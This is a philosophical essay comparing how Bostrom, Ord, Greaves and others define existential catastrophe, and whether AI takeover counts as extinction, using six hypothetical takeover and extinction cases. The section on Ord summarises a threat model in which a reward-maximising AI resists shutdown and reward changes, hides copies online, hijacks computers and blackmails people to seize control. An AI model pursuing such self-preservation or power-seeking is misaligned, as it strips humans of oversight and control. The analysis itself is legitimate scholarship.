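# Whether definitions of existential catastrophe treat AI takeover and human extinction as equivalent

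## How human extinction and AI takeover differ

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends or ruins humanity's long-term future. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition but agree more about the examples. These usually include human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. People often mention the two together, partly because the best-known takeover stories end with everyone dead.

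Yet the futures that follow may have very little in common. If an asteroid wipes out all intelligent life on Earth, no intelligence that began here survives. After an AI takeover, machines would still run factories, and they might settle other star systems, create new minds, or keep some people alive. Whether both events count as existential catastrophes, and whether they are equally bad if they do, depends on what one thinks an existential catastrophe destroys.

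### Three different events

Human extinction means that no member of the human lineage is left. The lineage includes species descended from *Homo sapiens* and human minds uploaded to computers, so humans have not gone extinct if our descendants merely become unrecognisable to us. Total extinction means that no intelligent life that originated on Earth is left, including AI. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not any humans survive.

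William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, distinguished human extinction from AI takeover in a written debate in March 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Participants in the debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted by Tremlett (2025), had to say whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. A footnote defined "our" as referring to Earth-originating intelligent life. MacAskill saw that this wording would confuse people, because it means that someone trying to stop a superintelligent machine from killing every human is mostly not working on extinction, since the machine would survive. He therefore divided the field into four kinds of work, according to whether a future exists, who controls it and how well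 it goes.

| What happens | Human extinction | Total extinction | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid ends all intelligent life on Earth | Yes | Yes | No |
| A disease kills every human, and another species later evolves high intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| AI takes lasting control and lets humans live | No | No | Yes |
| AI takes lasting control and kills every human | Yes | No | Yes |

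Total extinction always includes human extinction, since humans are intelligent life. Human extinction and AI takeover can each happen without the other, and total extinction can happen without a takeover. Total extinction and AI takeover exclude each other, because an AI has to survive to keep control. An AI could in principle destroy everybody and then itself, but that would be total extinction caused by an AI rather than a takeover. Fin Moorhouse, a co-author of MacAskill's, said in Tremlett's symposium that it was hard to think of any AI catastrophe that left only ruins, without even AI survivors. Largely for that reason, Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life this century at well under 1%, while stressing that this was different from the chance of an existential catastrophe.

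Not everyone uses the words in these senses. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what "humanity" means in discussions of its extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes a definition by MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves under which "human" covers any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If an AI with that status counts as our descendant, it could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Torres points out that two people can then agree that we should avoid human extinction while one of them is working to build the successor the other fears. The narrower sense given above avoids this problem because, under it, an AI that replaces us is not a member of the human lineage, however admirable it may be.

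### Why extinction was too narrow a notion

The case for treating extinction as a special kind of disaster owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If that span were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Bostrom (2013) quotes the passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and estimates that a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years would make at least 10^16 lives of normal length, over a million times the number of people alive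 now. If the first war happened today, about eighty million people would survive, and on Parfit's view nearly all of that future would depend on them.

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the lesser war rebuild, but they might never do so. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) includes this among several disasters that belong beside extinction even though humanity survives them. War or disease reduces people to subsistence, and advanced civilisation never returns. Permanent dictatorship is a starker example. Advanced technology might let an oppressive regime control the whole world forever, so that most people who ever live do so in misery, even if nobody dies early. A regime that never fell would ruin the future about as thoroughly as if there were none, whereas one that fell after sixty years would be a horror with historical precedents. A permanent dictatorship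 is a lock-in, meaning a state of civilisation that is extremely unlikely to end once it begins. Bostrom's definition accordingly covers drastic and permanent damage to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life as well as its premature extinction. AI takeover can qualify on the same grounds as the dictatorship, whether or not it involves mass killing.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on whether preventing existential catastrophes should be the overriding priority, treats human extinction as neither necessary nor sufficient for such a catastrophe. It is not necessary because the dictatorship would count as one even though everybody goes on existing. Greaves gives two reasons why it is not sufficient. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy, and extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any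 sense that matters to a decision. Second, if other beings replaced us and had the intelligence and capacity for experience that made humans matter, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Some readers object to calling a dictatorship "existential" when nobody ceases to exist. Greaves has some sympathy with them but keeps the word for continuity, adding that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* offers a sensible compromise, proposing that people who mean extinction should say "extinction".

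Since nobody knows how the future will go after a catastrophe, any comparison has to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a war leaves its survivors with a 30% chance of rebuilding a civilisation worth 100 units and a 70% chance of dwindling away to a future worth nothing. The expected value of their future is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. This figure measures the survivors' prospects on the day after the war, not the value of either possible future, and it would change with the odds even if the two futures stayed the same.

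An impartial judgment gives equal weight to equal welfare, whoever has it. Greaves contrasts this with a partial point of view, which has special concern for humans, and argues that human extinction would plausibly be an enormous loss even on the impartial view. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and they alone have any realistic prospect of settling space. But something else might also have these traits. Bostrom likewise sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value. If an AI killed eight billion people, an impartial judgment would count their deaths in full, but it would also count whatever came afterwards, including the lives of beings with whom we have nothing in common. Two impartial people can still disagree about what makes a future good, such as whether it is better to bring a happy being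 into existence than to leave it uncreated.

### Six cases

Six hypothetical cases separate three questions that the terms "extinction" and "takeover" conflate: who dies, who rules, and whether anyone remains whose life can go well or badly.

In ASTEROID, an impact ends all intelligent life on Earth, including any AI, and none ever evolves again. This is the clearest case of total extinction, and it is useful because so little about it is uncertain. It is also improbable, since Bostrom considers the chance that an asteroid or any other natural hazard will cause human extinction within a century or so extremely small.

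PANDEMIC is harder to classify because all humans die but other animals survive, and no AI yet exists that could keep itself running without us. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, suggested in Tremlett's symposium that an engineered disease might be the key route to the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, although it would leave most other species unharmed. Whether it would have that result depends on whether anything like human intelligence would evolve again. Eyes and flight have evolved several times in separate lineages, but Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that technological culture that accumulates over generations is not that sort of trait, and that there would be very little chance of another after us. Bostrom calls a replacement conceivable but "very far from certain", and even less likely if the great apes die with us. He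 adds that a replacement might not produce anything we would value. PANDEMIC is therefore human extinction at once, but whether it is also total extinction may remain unsettled for hundreds of millions of years. MacAskill avoided this problem by asking when the world passes a point of no return, where humans and most other mammals have died, technological intelligence will never reappear, and the ageing of the planet will eventually kill everything else. He tentatively put the chance of reaching that point this century at 1% to 5%.

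In EMPTY TAKEOVER, an AI without experiences kills everyone and expands through space. It may build on a colossal scale, but it never creates any being that can feel. By the definitions above, this is human extinction and AI takeover but not total extinction, because the AI is intelligent and came from Earth. Many people will find that classification perverse. Tremlett, who had set the debate's wording, did not accept it, because a world of unconscious machines and no humans was meant to be one of the key extinction scenarios. Greaves reaches the same result as Tremlett by adding the word "sentient". The best definition she can find in terms of extinction alone is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, *sentient* life, which includes EMPTY TAKEOVER.

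No one knows how likely an AI takeover is to leave a world without conscious beings. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, expects a single AI to take over and to be unconscious, since it would share neither our biology nor our evolutionary history. MacAskill was at least 80% confident that a takeover would leave many conscious AIs. Moorhouse offered an argument from octopuses, whose last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. If the worm was not conscious, then consciousness evolved more than once; if it was, then about a thousand nerve cells are enough for consciousness. Both possibilities concern nervous systems, so the argument is less useful for judging whether AIs running on silicon could be conscious.

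In RESERVE TAKEOVER, AI rules and keeps some humans much as we keep pandas. The comparison comes from *Beyond Existential Risk*, where a misaligned superintelligence takes power from humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and chooses to conserve *Homo sapiens*. RESERVE TAKEOVER does not specify how valuable the future is. The humans may be comfortable and may survive for a very long time, perhaps longer than they would have on their own. Neither kind of extinction occurs, but the humans have no say in what happens outside their reserve.

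In both RICH TAKEOVER and EMPTY TAKEOVER, AI kills everyone, but in RICH TAKEOVER it then builds a civilisation of beings with good lives. These beings might be the AIs themselves, but Greaves observes that even an AI with no experiences of its own could create large numbers of beings who live well, in which case its takeover, including human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe. For the victims, the two cases are identical up to the moment of death. Torres describes the killing of our species by a machine that itself counts as "humanity" as "more like genocide than omnicide", which accepts that something valuable survives without making the act any less monstrous.

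In the last case, CRUEL TAKEOVER, AI creates suffering on a vast scale. The sufferers may be humans it has kept alive, animals, or new minds it makes for its own purposes. Humans may or may not go extinct, and the AI need not be malicious. In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, distinguished accidental from intentional suffering and expected both to account for only a very small part of our descendants' energy use. But that is a guess about our descendants, and a misaligned AI that has seized control may use energy quite differently.

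## Bostrom's definition and where it places AI takeover

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk, first defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2009) used almost the same words. By 2013, he had redefined an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction" or with "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This defines a risk rather than a catastrophe. Greaves derives a definition of existential catastrophe from it by dropping the word "threatens", which seems faithful to what Bostrom meant.

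The word "premature" excludes endings that come as late as physics allows, which Bostrom calls "existential successes" if humanity has first realised a reasonably large part of its potential. The phrase "for desirable future development" matters more for AI. A civilisation of machines might have the potential to do almost anything, but applying the new wording to it requires a view on which kinds of development are *desirable*.

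Both wordings cover more than extinction. The 2002 paper has a grid that plots how many people a risk affects against how badly it affects them, with existential risks in the corner that is both global and "terminal". For one person, a terminal outcome could be death, permanent brain damage or a life sentence. The 2013 grid has new labels, and existential risks there are at least "crushing" in severity and extend to all or almost all future generations. In a footnote, Bostrom allows for fates much worse than death, which he calls "hellish severity", but he does not explore them. CRUEL TAKEOVER would belong in that part of the grid.

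### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. A bang is the fairly sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, whether accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater mental abilities and much longer lives. In a shriek, humanity attains some form of posthumanity, but it realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but drifts gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or nearly vanished.

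Bostrom listed eleven bangs, ranked roughly by how likely they were to end intelligent life. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, one place above an engineered virus and six above an asteroid or comet. In his example, somebody asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom also included "flawed superintelligence" among the shrieks, where a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues its faulty goals. The shrieks also include an uploaded human mind that improves itself until it dominates everyone else, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world.

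It is hard to see what separates the bang from the shriek. Both begin with a programming mistake and end with a machine in charge. Presumably everyone dies in the bang, while some people might survive the shriek. But Bostrom defines a bang as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and his example ends with a machine built on Earth filling the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. He describes the scenario as the end of "humankind", which fits his definition only if the calculating device does not count as intelligent life.

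Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom takes the opposite view. In a footnote, he considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He thinks this could be a crunch only if the machine were too limited to count as some form of posthumanity itself; otherwise it would be a shriek. (He wrote "whimper" instead of "crunch", but the footnote belongs to the section on crunches and makes sense only there.) A capable AI can therefore be a kind of posthumanity, even though posthumans were supposed to be something we might become.

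Machines could also cause a whimper. An appendix describes uploads and machine intelligences that copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Those that devote any resources to what we value lose ground to those that do not, and the winners' activities may involve no consciousness. Machines could end up with everything in this way without any single machine seizing power or anyone making a programming error. Bostrom's 2002 classification therefore had no separate class for AI takeover, which could fall into any of the four, depending on the details. He more or less dismissed only one version, a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability. He gave this scenario, popular in the mass media, an extremely small probability.

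### Technological maturity

The 2013 classification is based on technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible level.

| Class | Does humanity reach technological maturity? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out first |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives but collapses for good, levels off far too low, or keeps collapsing and recovering |
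| Flawed realisation | Yes | It gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes, with good prospects | Later events permanently ruin those prospects |

A flaw is dismal if it leaves only a small part of the achievable value within reach, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly fix it. Flawed realisation has two forms. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity has mature technology but fails to put it to good use. In an ephemeral realisation, things start well but are bound to degenerate. The machine competition described in the 2002 appendix now falls under ephemeral realisation. Bostrom includes subsequent ruination for completeness but thinks we can ignore it in practice, because all we can do about it today is try to reach technological maturity in a good state.

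An AI that had taken over the world would very probably be technologically mature. A civilisation can be technologically mature without having built every possible technology, as long as it could develop and deploy them quickly if it chose to. Bostrom writes in a note that a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines would already qualify. A takeover would produce stagnation only if the AI were rather weak and stopped progress permanently.

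Human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive classes. We can tell whether everyone has died, or whether technology has stopped short of the maximum, without any theory of what makes a future good. Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are partly evaluative. Bostrom compares the concept of existential risk with that of democracy. A jar of pebbles is obviously not a democracy, but we may have to take a stand on some question of value before we can say whether other things are.

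### When the machines are "humanity"

In Bostrom's class of human extinction, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, not just the human species, and "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He wants to allow for our descendants becoming another species, and thinks that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

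But nothing in the definition requires the later intelligence to descend from us, or to have left us alive. An AI that kills everyone and expands through space is intelligent, and it came from Earth. By the letter of the definition, humanity has survived and reached technological maturity. The takeover is not extinction, and if it is an existential catastrophe at all, it has to qualify as a flawed realisation. (If humans had already reached maturity with good prospects before the AI took over, it could be a subsequent ruination.)

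Bostrom's own example of an unconsummated realisation supports this reading. Machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but the machines lack consciousness, and the future is wealthy and capable "yet in a relevant sense uninhabited". He describes the class as one in which *humanity* develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use, and in this example only the machines are left to count as humanity. He does not explain how they replaced us, and the classification would be the same whether the biological minds were massacred or handed over control willingly.

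Bostrom also describes less extreme versions. The future might contain some consciousness, but far less than a better use of resources would have produced, or a vast quantity of experience of much lower quality. It might even contain vast numbers of very happy minds but lack "some other crucial ingredient" of the best kind of future. So a universe full of contented machines could still be a flawed realisation if it lacked something important enough to account for most of the value. Bostrom does not quantify how much has to be missing.

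The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which appears on the same website as Bostrom's paper, says that replacing ourselves with intelligent machines need not be an existential catastrophe, although it might be one if the machines' quality of life were far inferior to that of humans. This standard is more lenient than the paper's, which compares the machines' future with the best one achievable rather than with human lives. Machines that lived about as well as people do now would meet the more lenient standard but could easily fail the paper's, because Bostrom thinks mature technology could make lives much better than ours.

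### Comparable seriousness

The 2013 paper comes closest to treating takeover and extinction as equivalent when Bostrom calls the other three classes "of comparable seriousness" to human extinction, since they too would crush nearly all future generations and might lose a similarly enormous amount of expected value. This is weaker than equivalence, because two losses can be nearly the same share of the whole and still differ by a huge amount. Suppose the best future is worth 100, extinction leaves 0, and a certain flawed realisation is worth 5. The losses are then 100 and 95. Bostrom estimates that the part of the universe we could reach might support at least 10^54 years of experience for human minds running on computers. If value tracked those years, the 5% difference between the losses would be 5 × 10^52 years, vastly more than people would live on Earth over the next billion years.

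Bostrom also denies that an existential catastrophe has to be bad, all things considered. Every premature extinction of humanity counts, including any that would be relatively benign on some theories of value, and an existential catastrophe might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. If the impact in ASTEROID came just before an AI could begin CRUEL TAKEOVER, it would be an existential catastrophe and perhaps also a mercy. This reverses his position in 2002, when he held that if humanity one day chose to die out, its extinction would not be an existential disaster provided that non-existence really was the better option.

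Since 2013, calling two events existential catastrophes has not indicated which is worse, though maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, treats them alike. The change also means that premature extinction qualifies regardless of how bad anyone judges it to be, while a takeover by a mature AI qualifies only if the resulting future is bad enough.

### Unfriendly AI and a fanatical upload

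Readers noticed the problem with "humanity" before the paper came out. In the LessWrong forum thread *Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity"*, which discussed a draft from December 2011, one commenter found it strange to use such a warm word for Earth-originating intelligent life, and pointed out that unfriendly AIs, the forum's name for misaligned ones, also fit that description. A reply agreed that such AIs are "Earth-originating" and "intelligent" but doubted that they are "life". The next reply argued that any definition of life that excluded them was probably wrong, and that it would be better to define life as whatever persists by copying.

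Bostrom can hardly deny that machines are alive, because uploaded human minds would then not be alive either. A humanity that moved into computers would count as extinct, yet his estimate of 10^54 years consists of years lived by such minds. Denying that machines are alive would otherwise solve the problem, since every takeover in which all humans die would be extinction. It would also explain why the calculating device is listed among the bangs.

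Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, uses the same difficulty to construct a counterexample to the 2002 wording. Somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist, and the upload copies itself into a whole population, which becomes superintelligent, destroys humanity, colonises the cosmos and flourishes. Under the 2002 wording, this is not an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived with its potential intact, even though our entire lineage has died by violence. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction. Definitions that mention only our species face the reverse problem, Good Extinction. *Homo sapiens* might evolve over millions of years into something wiser and kinder, and these definitions would wrongly count that as a catastrophe.

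Torres's extremist is not the best example for this purpose. Torres concedes that it relies on a transhumanist idea of potential, tied to ever-growing productivity, knowledge and power. Bostrom had already listed takeover by an egoistic upload among the shrieks, and under the 2013 wording he could reply that a universe of fanatics is not a desirable development. An uploaded human also arguably belongs to the human lineage. The reply about desirability no longer works in RICH TAKEOVER, which replaces the extremist with an AI built from scratch whose successors have lives that are good by any reasonable standard.

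Torres proposed counting only catastrophes that are terminal for our current population or for "any future population that we care about". This definition includes the massacre but not the case of the kindly descendants. It also makes the classification of a takeover depend on who "we" are, so someone who looks forward to machine successors will classify it differently from someone who dreads them.

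Torres also argued that there is no fact of the matter about what "potential" means. An anarcho-primitivist, for example, might hold that life will reach its full potential once we go back to hunting and gathering. Torres also objected that "intelligent life" might include chimpanzees that outlived us, though Bostrom's 2013 note on "intelligent" seems to exclude them. Finally, the word "permanent" excludes a disaster that cripples civilisation for a billion years if civilisation eventually recovers.

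Permanence is also hard to apply when recovery is unlikely but possible. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to avoid it as any other. But if we call it one and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent. RESERVE TAKEOVER raises the same puzzle if the humans in the reserve have a slight chance of regaining control.

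### Adding sentience

Greaves revises the extinction clause, widening it from the human species to intelligent and sentient life, where sentience is the capacity to have experiences that can go well or badly. She then considers restricting this to life on Earth, but that would count humanity as lost if it had merely moved to other planets. With no restriction at all, the end of all such life from Earth wouldn't count if an unrelated alien civilisation survived. She therefore arrives at Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, and suggests reading "humanity" as short for that phrase in any definition of existential catastrophe.

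On this reading, EMPTY TAKEOVER counts as extinction under Bostrom's definition. It would count even if dogs and crows lived on among the machines, because on the natural interpretation both adjectives have to apply to the same beings. A takeover by sentient AI would still not be extinction. The drawback is that we could not classify a real takeover without knowing whether the AI had experiences, and nobody knows how to find that out.

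Greaves allows in a footnote that an AI with no experiences might create beings who live well. She writes there that we ultimately want large numbers of beings with high welfare to exist throughout the long future.

This fits awkwardly with the definition. When the last human dies, no intelligent and sentient life from Earth remains, which looks like extinction whatever the AI goes on to create. If extinction has to be final, we cannot classify the takeover until we know what the AI will do next. Greaves does not need to settle this, because she prefers a definition in terms of expected value. Still, her footnote shows a limit of the repair. Whether the survivors are sentient is a proxy for whether the future will contain good lives, and the proxy fails when the beings in charge are not the ones who live well.

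### The six cases

Without Greaves's amendment, Bostrom's 2013 definitions classify the six cases as follows.

| Case | Class | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| ASTEROID | Human extinction | Yes |
| PANDEMIC | Human extinction | Yes |
| EMPTY TAKEOVER | Flawed realisation | Yes |
| RESERVE TAKEOVER | Flawed realisation, or permanent stagnation if the AI is weak | Not if the AI's civilisation as a whole realises much of the achievable value |
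| RICH TAKEOVER | Flawed realisation or none | Only if it falls far short of the best achievable future |
| CRUEL TAKEOVER | Flawed realisation | Yes |

Bostrom counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe whether or not another intelligent species evolves after us. Read strictly, his definition of humanity would include that species, which would make PANDEMIC puzzling. He evidently does not intend this reading, since he writes of a new species filling "the niche vacated by an extinct humanity".

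The humans in RESERVE TAKEOVER are much like a prisoner serving a life sentence, which is one of Bostrom's models for a terminal outcome. But their captivity doesn't settle whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe under his definition, because by "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, and they are now a very small part of it. If the AI fills other galaxies with good lives, that larger humanity may be realising its potential rather well. I suspect few people would accept this on behalf of the captives.

 

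RICH TAKEOVER is the hardest case, and we should not judge it by what the AI does at first. Bostrom points out that a newly mature civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources ultimately available, so a delay of several million years is brief. An AI could spend its first million years on joyless construction and still avoid a flawed realisation if good lives followed. A view that Bostrom raised in 2002 could support a harsher verdict. It holds that much of what is desirable about a posthuman world is that people now alive get to enjoy it. On that view, even a delay long enough for almost all of us to die of old age would be a shriek, and so would a takeover that killed everyone, however good the lives that followed. Bostrom thought this reflected a profound problem about value, which he did not try to resolve.

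## Ord's definition and the meaning of humanity's potential

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In his account, humanity loses that potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, and he sorts catastrophes into three kinds by what gets locked in. Extinction is a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse is a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia is a world where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* uses the same three categories.

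In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the two forms of existential catastrophe that leave people alive. In one, the environment is ruined and the survivors remain foragers permanently. In the other, people live in "a world in chains" under a totalitarian regime.

A dystopia can be free of cruelty and even welcome to the people who live in it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", in which people never recognise some important harm or injustice, commit forever to a single fundamentalist religion, or deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Keeping civilisation permanently in its present state would also qualify if we could have done far better. Ord compares this with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the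 time, but the choice may already have ruined the rest of their life.

### Where unaligned AI belongs

Ord put the chance that unaligned AI destroys our potential this century at about 1 in 10, and his account of how it might do so fits more than one of his three forms of existential catastrophe. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract published in the magazine Nautilus, he argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future because of their mental abilities, and that they may lose that control if they build something with greater abilities. An agent that learns to maximise a reward would have reason to gather resources, avoid being switched off and stop anyone from altering the reward. People would predictably interfere, so it would also have reason to take control of the future from them.

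No step of that argument requires anyone to die. Ord also sketches one route to power, in which an AI hides thousands of copies of itself online, hijacks millions of computers, steals money, and pays, persuades or blackmails people into working for it. From there it might improve its own intelligence, invent new weapons or manipulate world leaders. It might also have the humans under its control use weapons of mass destruction on the rest, but Ord writes that even this would "cripple" humanity, not that it would cause extinction.

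For takeovers that leave people alive, Ord uses examples from fiction. Attempts to give an AI human values might produce the shallow contentment of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, or the helplessness of *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people from everything, including their own choices. Ord calls even these "sort of best-case scenarios", because they assume that the builders at least tried to give the AI human values. Kritika Maheshwari's review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, describes a slightly wider range, in which the system that succeeds us might allow a decent outcome if we are lucky, or might trap us in a dystopia forever. In Ord's view, then, losing control of the future is extremely dangerous but not quite the same as losing our potential.

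A takeover that kills everyone is extinction, and one that keeps people under permanent bad rule is a dystopia. EMPTY TAKEOVER is harder to classify. Its world contains no humans, which makes it extinction, yet Ord lists the voluntary version, where we hand everything to unfeeling machines, as a dystopia. The two worlds could be identical. The choice of label doesn't affect whether a catastrophe has occurred, but Ord's example shows that, for him, a "civilisation" can be intact without any humans.

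### New moral agents

Ord focuses on humanity because humans alone, as far as anyone can tell, are "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument". They can examine the world and decide to do what is best, and if they fail, that ability vanishes. He does not think that only humans count, and holds that the value of what they do depends partly on its effects on other animals, the environment and any creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. He adds that if humans "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them.

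A moral agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them, which differs from being able to live well or badly. A baby has welfare but cannot weigh reasons, and a machine without experiences might conceivably weigh reasons but have no welfare. Greaves identifies humanity partly by its capacity for good and bad experiences, whereas this passage identifies it by its capacity to pursue what is good.

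A misaligned AI might count as part of humanity under Ord's definition. We would have given rise to it, even if only by accident. Its misalignment doesn't rule this out, since the makers who reject its goals might be wrong, as a slave owner would be if his child rejected the family business on moral grounds.

The AI in Ord's own chapter is a poorer candidate for moral agency. It overpowers us out of a "single-minded preference to maximize its reward". It might know every published moral argument and still treat them only as tools, mainly for predicting and persuading people. Killing eight billion people would be further evidence against its moral agency, but not conclusive evidence, because Ord's test is about a capacity that a being can have and still use abominably. Humans have committed genocide, and we do not infer from this that our species lacks moral agency.

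On Ord's definition, whether RICH TAKEOVER is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the AI that starts the new civilisation responds to moral reasons, even if the lives in that civilisation are exactly as good either way. Suppose that the best future open to humanity is worth 100 and that the AI's civilisation will be worth 80. If the AI is a moral agent, it belongs to humanity in Ord's extended sense, and humanity keeps 80 of its 100. The killing is then the worst crime in history but not an existential catastrophe. If the AI does not respond to moral reasons, humanity has died out and its potential has fallen from 100 to nothing, because the 80 belongs to somebody else.

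Someone who takes Ord's test strictly can say that an amoral AI has destroyed our potential even if the galaxy is full of flourishing beings. This may seem perverse, but we already accept something similar about aliens. If a distant civilisation did wonderful things after ASTEROID, the impact would still have destroyed *humanity's* potential, and the aliens would only make the universe as a whole less bleak. On the strict reading, the AI is likewise separate from humanity, even though it originated with us.

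The beings that the AI creates are harder to exclude from humanity than the AI itself, because they may be moral agents even if the AI is not. We gave rise to the AI and the AI gave rise to them, so perhaps we "somehow" gave rise to them too. Humanity would then have ceased to exist when the last human died and existed again once the first of the new beings appeared, possibly after a million years in which there were only machines. This is hard to describe using Ord's account of potential. He defines it as the set of all futures that remain open to us, including those we do not yet have the means to reach, and he holds that our choices can close off futures but never open new ones. If the new beings count as humanity, their future was open all along and we never lost it. Whether human extinction was an existential catastrophe would then depend on what the AI created long afterwards.

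### Comparison with Bostrom

Greaves considers Ord's and Bostrom's definitions "essentially equivalent". Ord leaves extinction out of his definition only because he thinks mentioning it is unnecessary, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. He uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", and he means the loss of potential to be permanent, although his wording does not include that condition.

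This is a fair summary of what the two philosophers were trying to capture. But if the sentence about moral agents is a strict test, the definitions differ on AI, because a machine can be intelligent without responding to moral reasons. The table shows which kinds of AI would count as part of humanity under Bostrom's wording, under that wording with Greaves's addition of sentience, and under a strict reading of Ord.

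| The AI is intelligent and ... | Bostrom | Greaves | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither sentient nor responsive to moral reasons | Yes | No | No |
| sentient but not responsive to moral reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| responsive to moral reasons but not sentient | Yes | No | Yes |
| both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If an amoral AI is in charge in RICH TAKEOVER, its civilisation might still be about as good as anything humans could have achieved. That outcome is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and developed desirably, but it is one under a strict reading of Ord's. The two definitions are equivalent only if we treat Ord's sentence about moral agents as an illustration of his shorthand. That reading is hard to defend, since Ord says he focuses on humans because they are moral agents.

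Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also differ on PANDEMIC. A species that evolved intelligence after us would originate on Earth, so Bostrom's wording excludes it only on a charitable reading. Ord's wording excludes it without one, because we would not have given rise to that species in any ordinary sense.

The definitions would disagree in practice only if an AI indifferent to moral reasons still filled the future with good lives, and many people who worry about AI would think that combination unlikely. Greaves's remark could be roughly true of the scenarios people fear but false of RICH TAKEOVER.

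### What potential measures

Even if we knew who counts as humanity, we would still need to know how much potential it has. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Ord made "a deliberate choice" not to define precisely how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

Humanity's potential can't be defined by the set of possible futures alone. Maheshwari points out that the futures open to us include wars, genocides and long ages of misery, and that extinction closes those off as well. If losing possible futures were bad in itself, we would have to regret losing the dreadful ones. She suggests either counting only the good futures, or saying that extinction is bad because it prevents us from fulfilling our *positive* potential. Both suggestions are sensible, but we would still need a way to convert a large set of futures, which differ in value and likelihood,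 into an amount that an event could halve.

Greaves examines three ways to define humanity's potential. The simplest is to equate it with the value of the best future that remains possible. This fits the everyday idea of a child's potential, and it explains why potential can only fall. In Greaves's example, you stay home from a party where you would have met the love of your life. That future is perhaps gone, and nothing you do later will make it possible again.

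Her first objection is that practically nothing becomes impossible. Even after total extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, so the best possible future would be as good after ASTEROID as before it. One could reply that only realistic possibilities should count, but then we have to say how probable a future must be to qualify as realistic, so the definition depends on probabilities after all.

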